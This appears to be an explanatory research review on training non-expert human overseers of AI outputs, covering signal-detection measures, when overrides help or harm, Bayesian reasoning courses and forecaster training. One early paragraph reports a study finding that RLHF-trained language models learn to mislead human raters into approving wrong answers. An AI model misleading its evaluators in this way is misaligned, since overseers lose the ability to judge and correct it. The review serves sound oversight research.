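# Can non-expert overseers be trained to judge AI outputs reliably?

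## What an overseer of AI outputs has to do, and how training is tested

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer decides whether to accept, correct, reject or challenge something an AI system has produced. The overseer is often a non-expert, meaning someone without specialist knowledge of the output's subject. Many professionals fit this description. For example, a caseworker may know benefits law thoroughly but not know how a statistical model arrives at a risk score. Developers, employers and legislators all rely on non-expert overseers. Training is a common response to the worry that they will miss problems, and experiments can at least partly settle whether it works.

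Some overseers are raters, who judge a model's answers so that developers can train on the judgments. Developers usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a second model to imitate the ratings and then tune the first model to score well with it. The finished system can therefore end up making the kinds of mistakes that raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that raters with three to ten minutes per answer misjudged between 31% and 59% of answers, depending on the task and the model.

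Operators approve or reject outputs in the course of their work, as a loan officer or a nurse might. The EU's AI Act gives them a legal role by requiring organisations that use a "high-risk" system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give contrary evidence too little weight (European Commission, *Article 14*). These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline). The EU's data protection supervisor has cautioned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself improve outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

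Another kind of overseer is the person who contests a decision about themselves. Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*, of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention, and to contest the decision, in certain cases where a machine alone decided. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a further right to an explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played. A contester usually sees a single case, has a stake in it, and can only get someone else to review it, whereas an operator can reverse the output immediately. This difference in powers greatly affects how good the overseer's judgment has to be.

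### Four questions about human judges

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, set out the research problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). If developers teach a system what people want by asking people a very large number of questions, the result depends on how good the answers are. Irving and Askell focused mainly on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, but they thought most of their research questions applied to any method that learns from human judgment.

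They asked how skilled people are as judges by default. An untrained person picked at random may fall for a persuasive fallacy, and a system that learns from that person's verdicts may learn to produce persuasive fallacies. They also asked whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. An experimenter could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had longer to think. Ideally, a test for good judges would need no answer key, but they did not assume that such a test exists.

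Their third question was whether judging ability transfers across domains. Expertise often doesn't, but they thought skill in weighing arguments might transfer better than knowledge. This matters because the eventual aim is to use these judges on questions to which nobody has an independent answer. They also asked whether training makes people better judges. The candidate methods included practice, peer review, debiasing, tournaments and argument mapping (drawing an argument's structure as a diagram).

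Forecasting was the hopeful precedent, because some amateurs had stayed unusually accurate for years and brief training in probability had improved people's forecasts. Irving and Askell imagined a similar programme to find, train or assemble "superjudges", people who judge reliably enough that a system optimised to convince them would give true and useful answers.

How good a superjudge would have to be is less clear. In their view, debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It helps a judge who can follow an argument and drops a bias once somebody points it out, but it makes a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed do worse, because the debaters learn to confirm it. If so, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this "only intuition" and named two ways it could be wrong. The range of ability between clear failure and clear success could be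 very large, or the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether most people are above or below the threshold.

This makes a training result hard to interpret. If the threshold is sharp, a five-point gain in accuracy could make no difference or a large one, depending on how accurate the trainees were to begin with. For the simplest kind of oversight, though, a threshold can be worked out by arithmetic from only a few measures.

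### Measuring judgment

Much recent work treats checking AI outputs as signal detection, a framework psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In this case, the signal is a wrong output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the framework to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. Someone who flags 8 of 10 faulty summaries has a hit rate of 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly flags, so 9 flags among 90 sound summaries make 10%. (Usage varies, which can trip up a reader of the original papers. For Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, a "hit" is following correct advice, and a "false positive" in the study by Wen and colleagues is a wrong answer that the rater approved,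 which would be a miss here.)

Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting everything. Together they yield two further quantities. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and response bias is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the quality of the output. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are:

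- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An overseer with H = 80% and F = 10% has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of +0.22, a slight leaning towards acceptance. Suppose this overseer takes a course of alarming stories about AI mistakes, and afterwards catches 90% of wrong outputs but also flags 20% of correct ones. The hit rate has risen by ten points only because the course made the overseer more suspicious, which moved c to −0.22. Discrimination (d′) is still 2.12.

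*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction in terms of losses, separating the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Which loss is larger depends on the task, and Berger and colleagues give two contrasting examples. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people could have gained a lot by accepting more of the advice. In a task on book reviews, the people (88%) and the AI (84%) were both accurate, and response bias was already near neutral. To improve substantially, people would have had to get much better at telling cases apart, so training that suited the first group might not help the second.

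There are also errors that training cannot help overseers catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the cues to an error are accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can detect them. Training addresses detection, but if the screen shows only a risk score, there may be no cue to learn.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. An overseer who says they are 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts, but gets only 70 right, is overconfident.

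The remaining terms describe what happens to a gain after the course. Retention is how much of the gain remains after a delay. If a course raises the hit rate from 60% to 80% and the rate is 70% three months later, with false alarms unchanged, half the gain remains. Near transfer is improvement on new problems of the kind practised, as when someone who trained on AI summaries of medical leaflets gets better at judging summaries of other leaflets. Far transfer is improvement in a different task or setting without a reminder of the training, as when the same person gets better at spotting flaws in AI tax advice.

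### 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks every answer and reverses the ones that look wrong.

Of the 50 wrong answers, the overseer catches 40 and misses 10. Of the 950 correct answers, the overseer wrongly flags 95. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. Each question has only two choices, so reversing the flagged answers fixes 40 errors and creates 95 new ones. With the 10 missed errors, the final set has 105 errors, compared with 50 if the overseer had changed nothing.

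The cause is the base rate, how common errors are before anyone looks. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small rate of false alarms applies to a very large pile. In general, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. Without an overseer the error share is p. With one, it is the missed errors plus the spoiled correct answers:

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

Overriding helps only if this is smaller than p, which simplifies to

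**pH > (1 − p)F**

Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overseer's reversals are right. The table gives the false-alarm rate above which overriding lowers accuracy.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Limit on F when H = 80% | Limit on F when H = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

As the right-hand column shows, even an overseer who catches every error of an AI that errs 1% of the time does harm if they wrongly overturn more than about one correct answer in a hundred. Overseers also have to be more accurate to remain useful as the AI improves. With no change in skill, the overseer in the example helps when the AI errs more than about 11% of the time and does harm when it errs less often.

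This threshold of judge ability doesn't rely on intuition, although it is narrower than the one in the debate conjecture. It also bears on what to teach. An overseer made suspicious by the alarming course, who catches 90% of errors (H) but overturns 20% of correct answers (F), would leave 195 errors instead of 105. Teaching overseers to require stronger evidence before they overturn an answer would do better. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for how strong that evidence should be. When all mistakes cost the same, the evidence against an answer has to outweigh the prior odds in its favour, here 19 to 1. On the bell-curve model, an overseer who followed this rule but was no better at telling right from wrong (the same d′ of 2.12) would catch only 37% of the errors and overturn 0.7% of the correct answers. That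 would leave about 38 errors, compared with 50 if there were no overseer.

The original overseer becomes worth having if missing an error is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as spoiling a correct answer. An overseer is harder to justify on open-ended questions, because they must supply the right answer as well as spot the wrong one. If the replacement is right only half the time, the overseer needs twice the hit rate to justify the same false alarms.

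Real overrides can fail the condition too. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, made by people ranging from dermatologists to laypeople recruited online. When people disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, but when they disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time. In every 100 cases, people disagreed with wrong advice roughly 13 times and with correct advice roughly 21 times, so their overrides corrected about 10 answers and spoiled about 14. On those averages, accepting all the advice would have been slightly better.

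### When a flag leads to review

False alarms do less harm if a flag sends the answer to an expert instead of reversing it. In the example, 135 answers go to review. An expert who is always right corrects the 40 real errors and leaves the 95 false alarms unchanged, so 10 of the original 50 errors remain. The false alarms take time to review, bringing the total to about 3.4 reviews for each error corrected, but they don't make any answers worse. This is roughly the contester's position, which is far more forgiving for a non-expert.

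The hit rate now limits how many errors the process can correct, because the expert never sees an error that nobody flags. Even a tendency to flag too many answers may be tolerable. At H = 90% and F = 20%, the expert would review 235 answers and 5 errors would remain, so 100 more reviews would correct five more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. When errors are rare, most flagged answers are false alarms. At an error share of 1%, the original overseer sends the expert 107 answers, of which 8 are wrong.

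The benefit depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the expert is right 90% of the time, about 24 errors remain. If the reviewer is only about as skilled as the first person, the benefit may disappear. Berger and colleagues tested a design in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke ties between the first person and the AI. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than having people decide with the AI's advice in view. But the tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If they handled the 135 flags at those rates, about 59 errors would remain. This estimate is rough because the rates come from a different mix of cases, but it suggests that human review can produce anything from a large gain to a small loss.

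### What a training study needs

A convincing study needs to assign people at random to either the training or an untrained comparison group. The comparison group is necessary because people improve at a test by taking it, and random assignment is necessary because those who volunteer for training may be more careful to begin with. The study also needs to measure how well people judge AI outputs, since they can feel better at spotting errors without having improved. Yet a review that Peh and colleagues cite found that only 3 of 16 AI literacy scales measured performance.

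The test must contain correct outputs as well as incorrect ones. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, point out that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, and they recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones. Irving and Askell similarly asked that, in their own experiments, the experimenter know the true answer and the false answer be plausible, because if the truth is obvious, the honest side wins however good or bad the judge is. A test can also check whether each rejection names the actual fault, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did in a study of AI models acting as overseers, since a generally suspicious overseer can reject an incorrect output without having found what is wrong with it.

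A test is also more informative when it contains a realistic share of errors. An experimenter who wants many errors to study may make half the test items wrong, whereas an overseer at work might see one error in twenty items. An evaluator can put the measured rates into the override condition with the real error share, but people may flag differently when they expect fewer errors.

A delayed test is needed because overseers use their training for months or years, and a quiz in the last ten minutes of a course mostly measures recent memory. Finally, the test needs a new task, preferably several, because performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. For example, if a course teaches people to catch invented citations in AI-written reports, they should be tested some weeks later, without a reminder, on something different, such as a spreadsheet with a wrong formula in it.

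## Teaching Bayesian reasoning with natural frequencies

In the example of the 1,000 answers, the overseer caught 80% of the errors, but only about 30% of the flags were right. Calculating the second figure from the first requires Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Most people do this badly without help, and psychologists have spent decades looking for ways to teach it, mostly with problems about medical tests.

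A course in Bayes's rule wouldn't show overseers where an AI's answer is flawed, so there is little reason to expect it to make them better at telling sound answers from flawed ones. It could help them judge how far to trust their own suspicions, and therefore how much evidence to demand before overturning an answer.

### One screening problem, solved twice

Suppose 10% of people have a disease. A screening test is positive for 80% of the people who have it and 10% of the people who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

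Bayes's rule gives the answer as

**P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D|H) + P(not H) × P(D|not H)]**

H is the hypothesis (the person is ill) and D is the data (a positive test). P(H) is the base rate, P(D|H) is the hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, and P(D|not H) is the false-alarm rate. The question asks for P(H|D), the probability that someone with a positive test is ill. With the percentages filled in:

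- ill and positive: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- healthy and positive: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09
- ill, given a positive test: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47

The same problem is easier when it is stated as counts of people. Of 100 people, 10 are ill, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 90 healthy people, 9 test positive. So 17 people test positive, and 8 of them, or 47%, are ill.

This test has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the overseer in the earlier example, but the base rate is 10% instead of 5%, which raises the share of correct alarms from 30% to 47%.

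Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. They start from one population and split it into parts, so the 8 and the 9 already contain the base rate. The statement "80 of every 100 ill people test positive, and so do 10 of every 100 healthy people" is also true, but its counts are not natural frequencies. A reader who combines them gets 80 of 90, or 89%, because the two groups of 100 hide how rare the disease is. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) point out in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that a lone "1 of 10" means nothing until it is part of a breakdown of one population.

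People can make very large mistakes with percentages. Hoffrage and colleagues describe a 1982 study by David Eddy, which reported how 100 physicians answered a similar problem about breast cancer. The right answer was about 8%, but 95 said 70% to 80%. They seem to have mistaken the chance of a positive test given cancer, which was 80%, for the chance of cancer given a positive test.

Neglect of the base rate, a common explanation for errors in Bayesian reasoning, may not be the only cause. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which Villejoubert and Mandel made both possible answers equally common beforehand, so that ignoring the base rate could do no harm. Most people still went wrong, because they confused the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the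 hypothesis given the evidence. A lesson that only tells people to remember the base rate may therefore fail to correct one of their main mistakes.

### Why counts help

Psychologists broadly agree that natural frequencies help people with Bayesian reasoning, but disagree about why. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review more than two decades of this debate in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*.

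Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, whose 1995 experiments started this line of research, favour an account called ecological rationality. For most of human history, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time and keeping a rough tally. On this view, the mind handles tallies well because it evolved with them, whereas percentages are a recent invention. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which fails on Roman numerals even though its arithmetic is sound. Counts also require less calculation, a part of their account that doesn't depend on evolution. The percentages in the screening problem require two multiplications, an addition and a division, while the counts require little more than adding 8 and 9.

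According to the rival account, nested sets, counts work because they make it obvious that the 8 are inside the 10 and the 10 are inside the 100. Any wording or diagram that made this equally obvious should then work as well. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, distinguish the two accounts by mental effort. Under ecological rationality, people should process natural frequencies automatically, whereas under nested sets they should have to reason their way through the groups, which should be easier for people who are good at deliberate reasoning.

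Much of the evidence that Fenwick and colleagues collect fits the nested-sets account. People with better numeracy and working memory do better even with counts. In one training experiment, Sirota's team used diagrams to teach two groups of students, one with frequency wording and the other with wording about chances. Both groups reached 64% to 74% correct and were still at about 55% a week later, with no sign that frequency wording worked better. But the number format still matters when people have a diagram. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, people solved 6% of problems from a text with probabilities and 22% from a tree diagram with probabilities. With natural frequencies, they solved 42% from text and 60% from a tree.

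The two sides also disagree less than they did. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have said that their account always included the relations between sets and subsets. The safe choice for a course designer is to use counts and draw the groups, since both accounts support doing so.

### Showing people counts

A hospital or a software designer can convert percentages into counts before anyone sees them, so readers need no training. When the figures arrive as percentages, people need to convert them themselves, which a course can teach them to do.

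Rewriting probabilities as natural frequencies helps, but most people still cannot find the answer. McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis found that about 4% of people solved Bayesian problems stated in probabilities, compared with about 24% for natural frequencies. An earlier version of the analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), covered 30 papers and found that natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when both formats came with pictures.

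Natural frequencies also help professionals. Hoffrage and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 physicians on a screening test for colon cancer. Of the 24 who saw probabilities, only one got near the right answer of 5%, and the estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Of the 24 who saw natural frequencies, 16 got the right answer. Managers improved less. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 20% of their responses were right with percentages and 39% with natural frequencies.

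Many people still fail Bayesian problems stated in counts, even though the answer takes only one addition. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their working. When the problem came in counts, about half of the students converted the counts into probabilities and calculated with those. Only 9% of them got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who stayed with the counts. Only 18% of the students who saw percentages converted them into counts without prompting, and they got 53% right.

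The students chose their own method, so better reasoners may simply have preferred counts. However, the students with the most mathematical training were no more likely than the rest to calculate with counts, even though they got 50% of their answers right and the rest got 21%. Weber and colleagues think schooling more likely explains the choice of method, since German pupils spend years learning to treat probability problems as problems about percentages and may not regard counting people as proper mathematics. A course can try to change this habit of working in percentages.

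### Teaching people to make the counts themselves

The best-known test of such a course is Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer's *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), which compared two kinds of lesson. In rule training, people learned to pick the probabilities out of a problem and insert them into Bayes's rule. In representation training, they learned to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies by filling in a grid or drawing a tree. Each lesson took one practice session of an hour or two.

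Before training, almost nobody could solve the problems. Fenwick and colleagues report that immediately afterwards, about 60% of answers were right after rule training and 75% to 90% after representation training, and that both groups could also solve problems they hadn't seen before. So people could learn the formula quite well, and judging by a test at the end of the lesson, the choice of method would have seemed moderately important.

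The advantage of learning to draw counts looked much more important in the delayed tests. After five weeks, accuracy in the rule group had fallen to around 20%, while the people who had learned to draw counts stayed at a high level. Mandel adds that the last test came after five weeks in two of the experiments and after three months in another, and that on average the groups who drew counts did as well then as they had immediately after the lesson. They kept practically all of their gain, while the rule group kept about a third.

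Fenwick and colleagues report, however, that rule-trained people held at about 70% when they were offered a bonus for doing well on the delayed test. Mandel describes substantial losses after rule training in all the experiments, so it is unclear how fully the bonus prevented them. Interviews showed that some people had reviewed the material to earn the bonus, so the result is better evidence about revision than about memory. People can keep a formula usable if they have a reason to rehearse it, which an employer could provide with refresher sessions. Representation training seems to need less upkeep, which is an advantage for overseers who may go months without an occasion to use what they learned.

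Other teachers have found the same pattern over time. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students either the theorem or one of three methods based on counts (tables, grids and trees). All the groups did equally well on new problems at the end of the lesson, but four weeks later the theorem group solved fewer problems than the others. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage ran a one-hour class for medical students. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to convert percentages into counts solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula.

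The skill also carries over to harder problems of the same type. Hoffrage and colleagues gave people a short lesson on the simplest case, one test with two possible results, and then set them problems the lesson hadn't covered. They solved 81% of the problems with two tests and 40% of those in which one test had three possible results. This is near transfer, since the trainees still knew they were looking at a Bayesian problem and had all the figures in front of them.

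### Analysts and medical students

Mandel tested representation training on 43 intelligence analysts taking a military training course. They answered a set of problems, had a brief lesson in drawing frequency trees, and then answered a comparable set. Analysts regularly estimate how likely something is, but few learn how to revise such an estimate. According to Mandel, their training more often consists of warnings about biases such as overconfidence.

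Most studies ask people for the probability of one hypothesis. Mandel also asked for the probability of its opposite, which makes it possible to check whether the two add up to 100%. An analyst who gives a 60% chance that a suspect belongs to a group and a 25% chance that the suspect doesn't has made a mistake, whether or not the suspect belongs to the group. After the lesson, the sums of the analysts' paired probabilities were closer to 100%, and their answers were closer to Bayes's rule. The analysts also more consistently chose the option they had just called more likely.

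This is encouraging, but Mandel tested the analysts immediately after the lesson and had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) is the study that best separates the effect of showing people natural frequencies from the effect of teaching people to use them. In it, 577 medical students each answered one question in percentages and one in natural frequencies, before a one-hour course and again after it. The course began with five minutes on why Bayes's rule matters and five on drawing frequency trees. The students then spent half an hour working in small groups on real medical tests and twenty minutes discussing the results.

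The test questions were not about medicine, so the students had to apply the method to a new subject. In one question, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, 20% of the red mushrooms are poisonous, and 5% of the others are poisonous. The students had to find the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. The conversion that the course taught makes this easy. Of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of those are poisonous. Of the other 80, another 4 are poisonous. So 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, or 50%.

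| Share of students with the right answer | Question in percentages | Question in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 36% | 68% |
| After the course | 64% | 89% |

Untrained students given counts (68%) did about as well as trained students given percentages (64%), and the small difference could easily be chance. Feufel and colleagues had expected the trained students to do better. On these figures, an organisation that controls what its overseers see could get roughly the benefit of an hour's teaching by showing them counts instead of percentages. Combining counts with teaching would work better still, since the trained students given counts got 89%.

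Part of the gap between the table's columns may come from one puzzle being easier than the other, since the question in counts was about men in a choir and the question in percentages was about mushrooms. The students also saw the same two questions twice, about an hour apart, which may have helped them the second time. On the mushroom question, 173 students improved and 8 got worse. Repetition is unlikely to explain all of that improvement, but Feufel and colleagues had no untrained group, so they couldn't measure how much it contributed.

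### How much comes from practice alone

An August 2026 experiment suggests that practice can explain much of the improvement seen after training. For *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) recruited 256 laypeople in Britain through an online platform. Everyone began with four screening problems, including the one above whose answer is 8 of 17. The next day they worked through six new problems and then repeated the original four. They took the same four again 8 to 10 days later.

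The groups differed only in how they worked through the six practice problems. One group solved them without feedback. A second saw the key numbers in bold and colour and learned after each answer whether it was right. A third got the same feedback and also watched a 32-second animation in which icons of people split into ill and healthy, then into those who tested positive and negative. Half of each group worked on what a positive result means, and the other half on what a negative result means.

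All the groups improved, and most of the gain lasted. Among those who worked on positive results without aids, accuracy rose from 35% to 60% and was 59% at the last test. From the first test to the last, people who only practised gained about 24 percentage points, those with highlighting and feedback gained 23 to 26, and those with the animation gained 14 to 17. Neither aid had a consistent advantage over practice alone, even among people who got every problem wrong at the start and so had the most room to improve.

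People who had practised only on positive results also did well on questions about negative ones, getting 54% to 65% right. Pighin and colleagues rightly call this generalisation, but the new problems were very similar to the old ones. They reused the same numbers in mirror image, so the correct answer to the first was again 8 of 17. Since all the tests repeated the same figures, people may have learned the layout of these particular problems without learning much about probability.

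This experiment isn't evidence against representation training, which teaches people to convert percentages into counts, because every problem was already in natural frequencies, with blanks for an answer in the form "__ out of __". Participants also weren't taught a method, since Pighin and colleagues deliberately left out Bayes's rule and any worked solution, and the feedback didn't explain people's mistakes. A short lesson that does explain a procedure can beat practice. In a study by Talboy and Schneider that Fenwick and colleagues describe, a tutorial of under ten minutes, again with counts throughout, raised the share of people who solved at least one problem from just under 55% to about 70%.

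Pighin and colleagues do undermine before-and-after studies that lack a comparison group. If ten problems without feedback can add 24 points, the medical students' 28-point gain on the mushroom question isn't enough to show that their course's teaching was responsible. The parallel is imperfect because the medical students had far less practice on the test questions themselves and had to work with percentages. Even so, experiments that compared one teaching method with another, like Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's, provide stronger evidence.

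### Experts who manage without counts

A minority of people solve these problems correctly in percentages without help, and Fenwick and colleagues argue that research has paid too little attention to how they do it. They propose that people acquire a set of mental tools through practice, including Bayes' formula, trees, tables and rough comparisons, and learn which of them suits a problem. Natural frequencies may be unnecessary for a statistician, but they make one of these tools easy for a beginner to learn.

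In some training studies, how much students gained depended on what they already knew. When Kim's team taught South Korean medical students either frequency trees or Bayes' formula, both groups scored about 86%. Students new to the subject gained more from the trees, but those who had seen the formula before often did as well or better with the formula. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* reports a trial of four courses for students. All four worked, but students who were already good at mathematics generally learned more. The course built on double trees, which split the population by illness from the top and by test result from the bottom, suited strong and weak students equally and had the best results overall.

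Trees also become unwieldy as tests are added. With one test, a frequency tree ends in four numbers. Each further test doubles that, so ten tests give 2,048 numbers and twenty give more than two million. An overseer who has to weigh many signs at once will need another tool, and Fenwick and colleagues think the way to find it is to watch experts work. So far this is a research programme, and no one has tested a course based on it. Their study of mathematically trained people is still in preparation.

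### When nobody supplies the numbers

All these problems include the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so the only difficulty is combining them. None of the trainees had to decide whether an AI's answer was wrong.

Hoffrage and colleagues contrast textbook problems of this kind with learning from experience, in which people (and animals) see cases one at a time and gradually learn how often one thing goes with another. People often do this fairly well without being taught. An overseer could learn an AI system's error rate in the same way, but only by finding out afterwards which of its outputs were wrong. Many overseers approve an answer and never learn whether it was right. They are also unlikely to know their own hit rate and false-alarm rate, which are just as necessary for applying Bayes' rule.

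Even a published error rate may be the wrong one for a particular case. Suppose an AI system that assesses insurance claims is wrong 5% of the time overall, but 1% of the time on routine claims and 30% of the time on unusual ones, which make up about one claim in seven. If an overseer flags 80% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the correct ones for both kinds of claim, a flag is right about 7% of the time on a routine claim and about 77% of the time on an unusual one. An overseer who had mastered natural frequencies but knew only the overall error rate would calculate 30% for both.

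## Training volunteer forecasters in the Good Judgment Project

People who forecast world events have to find their own base rates, such as how often ceasefires collapse, and decide for themselves how far to trust a leaked report. Trials with forecasters can therefore show whether probability training helps people who must also gather and weigh the evidence. The best-known trial of such training took place in a US government contest between 2011 and 2015 and inspired the idea of training "superjudges".

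IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four forecasting tournaments of about nine months each. Five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities on political and economic questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training experiment that the project ran with its volunteers.

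The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. In the last two years about 83% were men, their average age was 41, and 67% reported some graduate education, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. They chose which questions to answer from 100 to 150 a year, and few could have been experts on most of them. The project paid them up to $250 in gift certificates for taking part, whether or not their forecasts were accurate.

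### The Brier score

The tournaments used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no question this comes to

**Brier score = 2 × (p − o)²**

where p is the probability given to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. (Many later authors leave out the doubling, so their scores are half as large.)

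Suppose one forecaster gives the missile test an 80% chance and another gives it 60%.

- If the test happens, the first scores 2 × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08 and the second scores 2 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.32.
- If it doesn't, the first scores 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 and the second scores 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

The bolder forecaster gains more by being right and loses more by being wrong. The score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. Someone who makes many forecasts at 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32. If the same person had said either 60% or 100% each time, the average would have been 0.40.

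In the tournaments, a forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the score for a question was the average over all its days, with lower scores being better. If an event happened, a forecaster who had said 60% for 50 days and then 90% for 50 days would score 0.17, compared with 0.32 for staying at 60%. Timely updates can therefore improve a forecaster's score, which makes the training results harder to interpret.

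### What an hour of training taught

The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or to an untrained control group. Every version of the training was designed to take no more than an hour. In the first year, one module covered probabilistic reasoning, and a separate one taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. The project merged the two modules in the second year and organized the material under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW in the third.

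The first six letters of CHAMPS KNOW stand for comparison classes, hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts when evidence arrives, mathematical models, post-mortems on past forecasts, and selecting which questions to work on. The other four cover politics and stand for knowing the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards.

A comparison class is a set of similar cases that supplies a base rate. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, when US intelligence agencies thought it highly probable that the country had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. There is no record that the analysts asked how common such weapons were. About 26 of 194 countries (13%) had them, as did 3 of 18 in the Middle East (17%). An analyst who starts at 17% needs strong evidence to end up near certainty, though these figures couldn't show whether Iraq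 had the weapons.

| Year | Control group's Brier score | Trained group's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the improvement as 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. Each year's difference was statistically significant, with roughly 100 to 200 people in each group. The first-year gain is about the difference between a perfectly calibrated person who is 70% sure of every answer, who scores 0.42, and one who is between 74% and 75% sure, who scores 0.38. That is a good result for an hour of training, but it doesn't turn an average forecaster into an outstanding one.

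It is much less clear which part of the hour of training helped. In the first year, the scenario module, which resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received, worked as well as the lessons on probability. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes were the most accurate, and the political principles had no overall link with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and they may have used comparison classes on questions where the past was a good guide. Post-mortems were associated with poor scores, probably because people hold them after a bad forecast.

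### How long the gain lasted

Trained forecasters were more accurate than the control group at both the start and the end of each season. A season is much longer than the few weeks or months covered by most studies of Bayesian training, and the questions kept changing, so the volunteers weren't just remembering practised answers. The improvement is still near transfer, since the volunteers were always estimating the probability of a political or economic event.

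The tournaments can't show how long the effect of a single hour of training lasts beyond one season, because returning volunteers stayed in the same group but the module changed between years. The advantage from training was larger among returning forecasters (13% in the second year and 9% in the third) than among new ones (10% and 3%), and the advantage among new forecasters could have been due to chance. Chang and colleagues analysed only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who stayed active, the trained and untrained groups would have become slightly less comparable.

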